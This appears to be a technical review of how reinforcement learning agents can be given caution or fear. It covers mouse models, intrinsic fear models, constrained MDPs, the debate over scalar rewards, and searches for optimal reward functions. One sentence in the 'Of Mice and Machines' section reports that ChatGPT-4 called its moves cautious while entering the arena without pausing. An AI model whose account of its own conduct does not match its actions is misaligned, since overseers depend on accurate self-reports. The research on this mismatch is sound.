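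In both models, a mouse's caution can keep it from learning whether the object is dangerous, but the models use predicted harm differently. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the threat prediction is separate from reward, exists before the mouse has any experience of the object, and can stop an approach by itself. Shen and Dayan's model also predicts harm separately, but it converts the prediction into an expected loss and weighs it against the exploration bonus in a single return.

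The brain evidence favours a separate threat signal, though not decisively. Shen and Dayan suggest that the same dopamine could set the mouse's beliefs about hazards or how bad it considers a threat to be. Their model also covers behaviour that the other model leaves out, such as how long visits last and why timid mice keep coming back. Nobody has tested the two models against each other on the same measurements.

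Akiti and colleagues themselves offer a third possibility, a model in which the mouse predicts how surprising the object will be. The mouse engages if it expects little surprise, investigates if it expects a moderate amount and stays away if it expects a lot, much like an agent with a Wundt curve. This model can also produce both bold and timid mice.

Neither team shows that the caution is innate. The mice were between 9 and 17 weeks old, and a starting belief about a toy could come from evolution or from earlier experience with other objects.

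### Making an agent move like a mouse

Another way to study caution is to build an agent that behaves like an animal. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, had eight thirsty mice cross an arena full of obstacles to reach water. A robot chased them and blew a puff of air at any mouse it caught. In a simulated copy of the arena, a learning agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff.

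The agent reached the goal without being caught about 80% of the time, close to the mice's 86%, but it headed straight there, while the mice followed the walls and often paused near the entrance. The agent visited 21.3% of the arena and the mice visited 77%. The places they visited overlapped by only 20.9%.

In one of two changes to the agent, Han and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards in its memory by 200 to imitate trauma. Suppose crossing the arena safely earns 1, getting a puff earns −1, and staying put earns 0. If crossing leads to a puff with probability p, the original agent should cross when p is below 0.5, but the altered agent should cross only when p is below about 0.005. With this change, the agent took more varied routes and followed the walls more, but it still didn't pause at the entrance.

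They also added a *variance penalty*. When the agent learns a state's value, it subtracts a multiple of the variance in Q-values across the actions available there. Suppose three actions near the robot are worth 1, 0 and −1, while all three actions in an empty corridor are worth 0.5. The variance is about 0.67 near the robot and 0 in the corridor. With a multiplier of 0.5, the agent lowers the value of the state near the robot by 0.33 and leaves the corridor's value unchanged. It therefore tends to avoid places where a wrong move would lose a lot of reward.

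With both changes, the overlap with the mice rose to 86.1%, and other measures moved closer too:

| | Original agent | Altered agent | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that began with waiting | 0% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| Average steps per run | 7.09 | 13.89 | 14.04 |

The rise in overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Han and colleagues point out, the measure only records whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often or how. Since the mice visited 77% of the arena, an agent that fearlessly covered all of it would score at least 77% on the usual overlap measures. The waiting and the length of the runs are better evidence of caution. But the researchers designed the penalty to make the agent wait like a mouse, so its success shows that the design worked but doesn't show that mice use the same rule.

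The rule could also fail in places that a mouse would avoid. If every action in a state is equally disastrous, the variance is zero and the agent receives no penalty, as in the trap in the door example, where every action is worth 0. The agent would also receive a penalty at a harmless fork with a large prize down one path, because one choice there is much better than the other.

A plain penalty for surprise didn't make the simulated mouse wait. Han and colleagues think this was because the penalty treated every surprise alike, including a sudden move from danger to safety. They also let ChatGPT-4, an older language model, control the mouse in a few trials. It described its moves as cautious but entered the arena without pausing, so an agent's own account of its caution can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

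Even the altered agent used the centre of the arena more than the mice did, and its behaviour depended on the size of the penalty. The mice also learned faster, avoiding the robot after a single puff, while ordinary learning agents usually needed several. Han and colleagues attribute this to inherited caution, but their comparison starts with adult animals, so it can't separate inherited caution from what the mice had learned earlier in life.

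## Learned fear and separate danger signals

Ordinary learning agents needed several puffs of air before they avoided the robot that chased them. An agent that stores its values in a neural network may also forget the danger later and repeat the mistake. One remedy is to add a second network that predicts only danger.

### Why a deep Q-network forgets disasters

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and her reward at each step equals her position. Each move takes her about 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. If she goes past either end, she falls off and the episode ends. A good policy is to climb until she is near the right-hand edge and turn back whenever she gets too close.

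A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learns a policy like this and then loses it. The network trains on experiences stored in a *replay buffer*, which usually discards the oldest ones. Once the agent stops falling, the falls eventually disappear from the buffer. The network learns from the remaining experiences that further right is better, and the agent ends up moving right wherever it is until it falls again.

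A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the falls. A buffer that keeps everything only delays the problem. If the agent falls 50 times in its first 10,000 steps and then stops, falls make up 0.5% of its experience at that point but only 0.005% after a million steps. This forgetting would not happen with a table of values.

### How intrinsic fear works

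Lipton and colleagues add a *fear model*, a separate network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe soon. The algorithm works like this:

1. The designer specifies which events count as catastrophes, such as losing a life in a game.
2. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm copies the last few states before it into a *danger buffer*. The number of states is the *fear radius*. Earlier states go into a *safe buffer*.
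3. The fear model learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of its training examples come from each buffer, with a label of 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
4. The DQN learns as usual, except that the algorithm subtracts a penalty from its learning target.

The new target is

r + γ × (value of the best next action) − λF(s′)

where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 8 and F is 0.6. The usual target is 8.2. With λ = 0.5 it falls to 7.9, and with λ = 40 it falls to −15.8.

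The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Half of the fear model's training examples therefore show danger, however long ago the last catastrophe was, so F isn't a true probability. Suppose danger states make up 1% of the agent's experience, and a particular state makes up the same share of both buffers. The fear model will score that state at about 0.5, although only 1% of visits to it come shortly before a catastrophe.

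Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training the DQN itself more often on catastrophes. This did no better than the ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent also needs to learn about the states leading up to a catastrophe.

### How much reward fear can cost

An agent with a fear penalty no longer maximises its original reward, so it might settle for a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger zones. If the fear model is accurate, an agent that maximises the penalised reward loses at most

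λε

of average reward per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01.

The best policy incurs at most 0.01 per step in penalties, so its penalised score is within 0.01 of the highest possible reward. The fearful agent chooses the policy with the highest penalised score, so its score is at least as high. Because penalties only subtract, the agent's actual reward is no lower than its penalised score, and so is also within 0.01 of the highest possible reward.

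The limit is less useful when λ is large. With λ = 40, which the researchers used for Adventure Seeker, ε = 0.025 would allow a loss of 1, the entire range of rewards. It is also less useful when the best policy has to stay close to danger. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave. If holding a razor against the skin counts as a danger state, the barber spends most of its working time in the danger zone, so ε is close to 1.

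A second theorem shows that the extra loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Neither theorem bounds the number of catastrophes the agent suffers while it learns.

### What the fearful agents did

The researchers tested intrinsic fear on Adventure Seeker, on Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on three Atari games:

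- In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every fearful agent stopped dying within 14 runs. The ordinary DQN kept dying periodically.
- In Cart-Pole, with a fear radius of 20, the fearful agents did far better than the ordinary DQN, which never stopped dropping the pole.
- In the Atari games, the fear radius was 5 and λ was 0.5. The fearful agents earned more reward in all three games. They also died less often in Asteroids, but about as often as before in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the fearful agent learned quickly.

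The fear radius made a large difference in Cart-Pole. With a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent earlier and distinguished slight danger from near-certain failure.

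The Seaquest result shows that a fear penalty discourages danger without forbidding it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that earns more points but causes more deaths. The success in Freeway probably has little to do with forgetting. The game gives points only for a completed crossing, so the ordinary DQN had nothing to learn from, while the fearful agent learned that being hit by a car was bad. The Atari results therefore don't separate the benefit of better memory from that of extra information.

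Intrinsic fear can't prevent the first catastrophe, because the danger buffer starts empty. The researchers also increase λ gradually from 0 to make training more stable, so the fear penalty is weakest when the agent knows least, the reverse of neophobia. In the door example, the agent would add its first danger state to the buffer just as it became trapped forever. The fear model has a separate danger forecast and penalty, but only the designer's list of catastrophes is innate.

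### Fear taught by example

An agent could avoid the first catastrophe if someone taught it what to fear. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* and compare it to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. They recorded 38 short image sequences that approached a fatal place and 38 that didn't, and trained a memory network to tell them apart. During exploration, the network compares the agent's last three images with the stored examples. If the match with a dangerous sequence exceeds a threshold, the agent gets a penalty.

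They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D environment with episodes of up to 150 steps. The agent gets a reward for finding a goal, while death simply ends the episode. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes:

| Source of fear | Steps per episode | Total penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Single images (an earlier method) | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 6.2 |
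| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 3.6 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 9.5 |

The earlier method made the agent die sooner. It compared single images and penalized the agent at every step, by about 0.49 on average, so dying early reduced the total penalty, as it does for any agent that receives a negative reward at every step.

With the newer method, the agent survived longer at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60 than it did without fear. At 0.95, the penalty applied only to very close matches, and the agent survived no longer than it did without fear.

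With a low threshold of 0.25, the agent receives a penalty for anything that loosely resembles the dangerous examples, so it may avoid safe places too. Sanchez and colleagues describe such agents as extremely averse to risk and compare them to people with generalised anxiety disorder, who may learn to fear irrelevant features of a frightening event.

The scores give only weak support for this comparison, because none of these agents learned the task. Their average reward for finding the goal was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. The agent with the 0.60 threshold also had a lower best reward than the one with the 0.25 threshold, so less fear didn't consistently lead to more success.

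The experiment shows that an agent can fear a place before it has died there. This fear is taught rather than innate, because someone who already knows the danger has to provide the examples.

### Fear copied from human drivers

People can also provide a danger signal without explaining what they fear. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained such a signal on the pulses of four people driving through a simulated maze. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood away from the fingers, which weakens the pulse there. In one recording, the pulse weakened before the driver hit a wall.

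Each person drove for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict pulse strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, from images of the driver's view. On new images, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, about 0.21 lower on average than that of random guessing. It predicted low values, which indicate stress, when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

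A simulated car then learned to drive with the reward

w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength

where w is the weight on the task. Suppose w is 0.25 and the task reward for speed is 0.8. In an open corridor with a predicted pulse strength of 0.9, the total is 0.875. Near a wall with a pulse strength of 0.2, it is 0.35. The car therefore has a reason to avoid the wall before it has ever hit one.

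McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: driving fast, travelling far from the start and finding a goal. Over ten runs of each, intermediate weights on the task, such as 0.25, gave the best results. Cars with a lower weight soon learned to avoid collisions but barely moved, while those with a higher weight took longer to learn.

Some of this caution may have come from a reward for staying alive, as in the imitation-learning tests, because the pulse signal is never negative and a collision ends the episode. If the signal averages 0.5, w is 0.25 and the discount factor is 0.99, a car that survives forever receives a discounted total of 37.5 points from the signal alone, far more than the 10 points it loses in a collision.

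A further test makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. McDuff and Kapoor replaced the pulse signal with a formula based on the distance to the nearest wall, which also gives values between 0 and 1. The car learned better from the pulse signal. They suggest that the pulse signal also reflected other dangers, such as turning at high speed.

In another experiment, the pulse signal's share of the car's reward shrank during training. It started at 100% in the first episode and fell as 1 divided by the episode number, reaching about 1% by episode 95. This car avoided collisions for longer than one with a constant weight of 0.25. Its fear was strongest at the beginning, whereas Lipton and colleagues' agents began with none. The car could start with fear because the pulse network had finished training before the car began to drive.

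### The cost of a fixed penalty

The simplest innate fear needs no training at all. Suppose the designer of the door example charges the agent 10 for opening any unknown door. Opening is then worth 20(1 − p) − 10, and staying is still worth 10. If the agent can't look first, the charge affects two doors like this:

| Probability of a trap | Stay | Open, without the charge | Open, with the charge |
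|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19.8 | 9.8 |

Because of the penalty, the agent opens neither door and loses 9.8 at the second, which a Bayes-optimal agent would open at once. The penalty depends only on whether the door is unknown, like the punishment for high novelty in the Wundt curve.

The penalty on unknown doors does less harm when the agent can look first. A door is no longer unknown once the agent has looked behind it, so an agent that plans ahead can avoid the penalty. When p is 0.2, looking first is worth 16.2 and is also the Bayes-optimal choice. When p is 0.01, looking first is worth 17.9, but the agent loses about 1.9 by being more careful than it needs to be.

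The charge can still help an agent with inaccurate beliefs. If the agent thinks p is 0.01 but 60% of such doors hide traps, opening one is worth 8 on average, so the charge leaves the agent 2 better off. If the agent cannot look, a blanket charge helps only if more than half of the doors it would otherwise open hide traps.

A penalty that scales with the forecast does much less harm. If the penalty is 10p instead of 10, opening the door is worth 20 − 30p. The agent opens the door with p = 0.01, and also the one with p = 0.2 if it can't look first. It stays in its room only when p is above 1/3. An agent with no danger term that believed the probability was 1.5p would make the same choices.

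Learned penalties can become as indiscriminate as fixed ones. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) simulates phobias in programs that plan routes across a grid. He finds that a large learned penalty can send an agent on long detours even when it can see the whole map and a safe, shorter route exists. He gives the example of a robot that learns to associate red with fire and then avoids a red car.

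### Limiting harm instead of charging for it

A penalty requires the designer to decide how much reward to subtract for a catastrophe. A *constrained Markov decision process* avoids this by measuring harm separately from reward and limiting that harm. *SHAPO* (2026) defines it as an ordinary Markov decision process with a nonnegative cost, c, added. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit, d. The process can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

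Suppose falling into the trap has a cost of 1 and d is 0.05, so the agent may have at most a 5% chance of falling in. If p = 0.01, it can open the door straight away. At p = 0.2 the risk is too high, so it looks first, which adds no safety cost.

When p = 0.1, opening the door immediately is worth 18 but breaks the limit, while looking first is worth 17.1 and carries no risk. The best policy within the limit is to toss a coin to choose between them, which is worth 17.55 and has exactly a 5% chance of ending in the trap. Because the limit applies to the average, it still allows the agent to take the full 10% risk half the time.

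The usual way to solve these problems turns the reward and the cost back into one number,

r − λc

where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts as the current price of harm. The program changes this price during training. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives the rule as

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

where η sets the size of each change. If the agent breaks the limit, the price of harm rises. If it stays within the limit, the price falls, which *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains leaves the agent free to concentrate on the reward and on any other limits.

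Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 10 at the door with p = 0.1. The agent opens the door every time, for an average cost of 0.1, so λ rises by 0.5 at each update. After 18 updates, λ reaches 9, and opening is worth 18 − 0.1 × 9 = 17.1, the same as looking first. If λ rises further, the agent looks first, its cost drops to 0 and λ starts to fall. λ therefore moves back and forth around 9, and the agent opens the door without looking about half the time.

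No fixed penalty λ would produce this behaviour. The agent always opens the door and breaks the limit when λ is below 9, and always looks when λ is above 9. At exactly 9 it is indifferent, and the reward gives it no reason to choose each option half the time.

The limit is built in, but the multiplier that enforces it also has to be learned from harm. If each update in this example uses 100 runs, about 180 runs end in the trap before the agent first holds back. This is acceptable in a simulator, but it doesn't help an agent with only one life.

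The usual design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has separate value networks for reward and cost, as does the constrained agent in the first section. But the agent combines the two forecasts when it improves its policy.

### Is a single reward enough?

Whether agents need more than one number is part of a wider dispute. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal (quoted in *Reward 2022*, a set of McGill University lecture slides from 2022). In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a different idea, that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception and language, can arise from maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment.

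Silver and colleagues argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk. They also consider a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They treat its knowledge of the danger as prior knowledge that helps it maximise its reward, and they acknowledge that it can't get this knowledge from experience. On this view, something about danger has to be innate, but it can be a belief instead of a separate reward.

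Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between three routes:

| Route | Speed score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Footpath | 0 | 10 |
| Back streets | 4 | 4 |

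An owner who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose the back streets. But no choice of weights makes the robot take them, because if the weights add up to 1, the back streets have a weighted total of 4, while the better of the other two routes always has at least 5.

This argument is convincing against weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designer could wait until the end of the trip and reward the robot with the lower of the two scores. The robot would then choose the back streets. But it would have to track both scores during the trip, so it would still need separate information about speed and safety.

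Vamplew and colleagues also point to *lexicographic* preferences, which put one objective strictly before another. An agent with such preferences might always choose the safest option and consider speed only to break ties. If risk can take any value, no single number can represent this ordering. But if risk comes in steps of 1% and speed never adds more than 10 to the reward, a penalty of 11 for each 1% of risk gives the same result. A strict ordering may also be undesirable, because at the door such an agent would not open it without looking even if the chance of a trap were one in a million.

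They argue from biology that animals have many goals that can't be combined into one signal. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They accept that the brain may have something like a common scale for value, but argue that where things fall on it changes with circumstances. Food, for instance, is worth more to a hungry animal.

This doesn't rule out a single reward, because the reward can depend on the animal's state. An animal that loses 5 units of reward for each second of pain and 0.001 for each second of hunger would deal with the pain first. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that brains have separate systems for detecting and predicting different needs. Silver and colleagues allow for this, since they write that an agent may use additional signals to help it maximise reward, and they don't guarantee that it will learn quickly without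 them.

The two sides differ more over design. Vamplew and colleagues think an agent that starts with a single reward could develop separate objectives of its own, but that building them in is more practical. They also think a single reward creates an unacceptable risk of unsafe behaviour in very capable systems, because designers often specify rewards badly. Separate rewards don't remove this problem, since a designer can also forget an objective. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't guarantee control of a superhuman system.

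### What a separate forecast adds

An agent can represent something like fear without a separate forecast. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) divides the ordinary value of a state into hope, from good outcomes, and fear, from bad ones. If a state gives a return of 10 with 70% probability and −10 otherwise, hope is 7, fear is 3 and the value is 4. As the agent has more good experiences there, the probability of the bad outcome falls, and so does the fear.

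Fear of this kind, like caution that comes from a starting value, depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. In the original door example, the trap is worth 0 and this fear is zero, but subtracting 2 from every reward raises the fear to 20p.

Fear derived from a value estimate also inherits that estimate's errors. In Broekens and Baarslag's simulations, agents that overestimated their control over outcomes kept gambling because the same error made the gamble attractive and kept their fear low. A separate danger model can also be wrong, but it can learn from different data, such as stored records of past disasters or a person's pulse, so it may still signal danger when the value estimate is wrong.

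Separate forecasts also make the agent's attitude to risk easier to change. At the door with p = 0.1, a penalty of 9 for the trap makes both opening and looking worth 17.1. An agent that has stored only these totals can't tell which option is dangerous, so the agent has to learn the values again if the designer later raises the penalty to 50. An agent that has stored a return of 18 and a risk of 10% for opening can immediately calculate that opening is now worth 13.

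People can also use the separate forecast. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system estimates each separately, it can detect that the right balance is uncertain and either refer the decision to a person or shut down safely. It can also report afterwards which trade-off it made.

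Lipton and colleagues used the fear model's scores to work out why some Cart-Pole agents kept failing. The agents' Q-values would have been much harder to interpret, because a low value could mean either danger or a lack of reward.

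## Searching for the reward function

The designers of the fearful agents chose what to penalise and by how much. A computer can instead try many reward functions and keep the one that produces the most successful agents, much as natural selection kept the likes and fears that helped animals to reproduce. If such a search produced a danger penalty whenever the world was dangerous, that would be good evidence that agents benefit from one.

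### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate two quantities that designers usually treat as one. *Fitness* is a score for an agent's whole life, such as the number of offspring an animal has or the number of parcels a robot delivers. Reward is the signal the agent learns from along the way. A search for the best reward function works like this:

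1. Choose a candidate reward function.
2. Draw an environment at random from the set in which the agent should do well.
3. Put a new agent there and let it learn from the candidate reward for a lifetime.
4. Calculate the fitness of the agent's history, which is everything it observed and did.
5. Repeat this in many environments and average the results.

The *optimal reward function* is the candidate with the highest average fitness. One of the candidates should reward fitness directly, for example by giving 1 for each parcel. The optimal reward function can't do worse than that candidate, because the search includes it.

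The search can find a reward function that captures whatever is true in every environment, such as that food is good. Each agent still has to learn where the food is in its own environment.

The idea of evolving rewards is older than this framework. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis cite a 1991 paper by David Ackley and Michael Littman on the interaction between learning and evolution as an early example. They also argue that rewards for curiosity and rewards for food differ only in degree, since both only predict reproductive success, though food predicts it more directly. By the same reasoning, an inherited fear of heights would be an ordinary part of the reward function.

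### Two boxes of food

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. The pair of corners varies between lifetimes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats.

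The agent learns Q-values, which start close to zero. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions that depended on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one version of the experiment, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The search gave these rewards:

| Situation | Best reward function | Best function that rewards only eating |
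|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other situation | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward function, a hungry agent loses less reward when it opens a box, so it practises opening boxes while they are empty and is ready when food appears. It also learns to run back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent rewarded only for eating tends to wait beside one of them. The agent that practises eats more over its lifetime.

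The negative rewards for hunger encourage exploration, even though they look like a punishment. They make starting Q-values of zero optimistic, just as subtracting 2 from every reward does in the door example. Singh and colleagues mention that events in an agent's life could also risk physical harm, but nothing in this experiment did, so the agent lost only time by being optimistic.

### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

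Rewarding something other than fitness helps because the agent is limited. Singh and colleagues show this with a simulated bird that looks for a worm in three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it gets there, and its model of the world doesn't record which corridors it has checked.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward function found in the search added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. It had almost seven times as much weight as eating. With this bonus, the bird checked the corridors in turn and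 averaged 408.7 worms. Unlike a count-based bonus, it recovers when the bird hasn't taken an action for a while, which suits a world where the worm keeps moving.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then changed the limitation. Their bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it planned no steps ahead, it acted at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, it could always find a route to the worm, and no reward function did better than a reward for eating. Between these extremes, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

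Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from its designer's. A short argument supports this for a Bayes-optimal planner whose prior matches the real mix of environments and whose objective is average fitness. The planner already follows the plan with the highest average fitness, so a different reward could not raise that average. This is true even in a world full of traps, because the planner already takes them into account. In a search over rewards for this planner, a danger term would therefore not improve fitness.

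The argument fails if the prior is wrong. A planner with unlimited computing time that badly underestimates the chance of a trap is still a limited agent, and an added penalty could improve its choices.

### Penalties for harmless things

In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the search did produce a strong aversion. A bird had to cross a grid with a dark room in the middle. The room covered two squares, which the bird's position sensor couldn't tell apart. The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the room was wrong. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, each time expecting that it might come out on the other.

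The best weights the search found were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for a bonus for rarely tried actions, and −0.963 for the recent errors of the bird's model. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate about six and a half times as often. Positive and negative errors cancel in the error measure, so it can distinguish a bad model from ordinary randomness. Almost the same weights worked in a second world, where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm.

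Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes this kind of penalty as "similar to anxiety". The bird avoids places where it keeps making wrong predictions after it has had a chance to learn. This differs from neophobia because the reward for trying new things is still positive. The search produced this penalty in a world without danger, since the dark room couldn't injure the bird. The researchers had included model errors among the options because they expected a penalty on them to help.

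In a stranger example from Sorg's thesis, an agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to its designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish, which are worth 1 each. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. When lifetimes lasted between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function heavily penalised eating fish. The agent had enough time to learn to fish but too little to benefit from it, so the penalty kept it eating worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms.

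A penalty in a reward function found by search is therefore weak evidence of danger. The fish were harmless and valuable, and the penalty only kept a slow learner from wasting its lifetime on them.

### When a search would produce innate caution

Sorg discusses an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about why people fear a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. People are imperfect at telling snakes apart, and someone who tests a mistaken belief about a snake may die. A general fear of snakes makes up for this limitation. The explanation applies to dangers that recur across many lives and that an individual can't safely learn about, which fits the earlier argument that beliefs about death must come from outside a single lifetime.

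The search must also finish before the agent meets the danger. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) use an agent's experience to improve its reward function during its lifetime. This could make a search more efficient, but it can't protect an agent from something that kills it on the first encounter.

A version of the door example shows what else the search needs. Suppose half of all doors are red and half are blue. Traps lie behind 60% of the red doors and 20% of the blue ones, but every agent believes that the chance is 1% for both. The agents can't look first. They know in advance about any charge for opening a door, and the charge affects their decisions but not their fitness. An agent then has this average fitness:

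| Charge in the reward function | At a red door | At a blue door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 for any unknown door | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 for red doors only | 10 | 16 | 13 |

If the search can penalise only unfamiliarity, it will select no penalty, even though many of the doors are deadly. It will select a built-in penalty for red doors only if the reward function can depend on colour. Any penalty above 9.8 has the same effect, so the size of the penalty doesn't measure the danger.

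A search over beliefs would do equally well. An agent that starts with the correct probabilities for red and blue doors also averages 13, without any penalty in its reward. Fitness can show that innate knowledge about red doors is useful, but not whether it belongs in the reward or in the prior. Singh and colleagues discuss a result by Wiewiora that makes the two even harder to separate. Adding a potential-based reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, is equivalent to changing an agent's starting Q-values.

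### A learned reward with one lasting aversion

Trying thousands of reward functions is practical only when they are simple. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) represents the reward function as a neural network with memory, which receives the agent's whole history. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the network's rewards. The algorithm calculates how a small change to the network would have changed the agent's learning, and adjusts the network to increase the task reward the agent collects over its lifetime. Only the reward network passes from one lifetime to the next.

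In the Random ABC task, a room contains three objects whose values stay fixed during an agent's lifetime but change between lifetimes. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward encourages the agent to try A and C in its first few episodes, then to keep returning to the better one. It discourages visits to B throughout the agent's life. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, so the learned reward encouraged the agent to return to A after it had tried both.

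For the agent, the aversion to B is innate, although it comes from the experience of earlier agents. The network receives it through a single reward number and is not given a separate measure of danger.

The aversion depends on more than the worst possible result. A can be twice as harmful as B, but it might also be very good. An agent that always chooses C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while one that tries both A and C and then keeps choosing the better one earns about 0.40. If A is bad, the agent has one poor episode and can then choose C for the rest of its life.

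Suppose instead that a negative A killed the agent for good. An agent that always tried A first would die half the time and otherwise earn about 0.54 per episode. Over a long lifetime, that averages about 0.27 across all agents, slightly more than the 0.25 from always choosing C. Deadly hazards therefore don't guarantee that a search for the highest average fitness will produce caution. Here, the search would rank a reward function that kills half its agents above one that keeps them all alive.

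Other tasks led to other learned rewards:

- When each lifetime had one hidden goal, the reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to stop exploring.
- When the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the reward began to discourage the agent's favourite choice a few episodes before each swap.

The learned reward also worked for agents with different controls or a different learning algorithm, because it specified what to seek rather than how to move. But a reward changes behaviour only through learning, so an agent that starts with a random policy may bump into B before learning to avoid it. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with one that passes on a trained policy with memory, and agents that inherited the policy behaved well from the start. Passing on a policy that already avoids B would therefore be safer if B were fatal.

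### A search over four drives

A preprint from November 2026 uses a simpler kind of reward, based on an old theory of motivation. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that bodily deficits create drives such as hunger and thirst, and that reducing a drive is rewarding. His theory followed the idea of *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature within a safe range. An agent receives a *homeostatic reward* when it brings its needs closer to their proper levels.

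Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents four needs, each relieved by one type of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or opening a box. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. It can grow a little at every step, and its event reduces it. The total drive is

V = the sum of w × h² over the four needs

where w is the weight of each need. The reward is the drive before the step minus the drive after it, added to the ordinary reward for the task.

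Of the reward functions that Metoyer found by search, the one that did best on a new task gives picking something up a weight of 0.632. The first pickup fully satisfies the need to pick things up, so it earns a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16. That need never returns, so later pickups in the same episode earn no reward. Dropping something and changing a door work the same way, and only the need for new views grows back.

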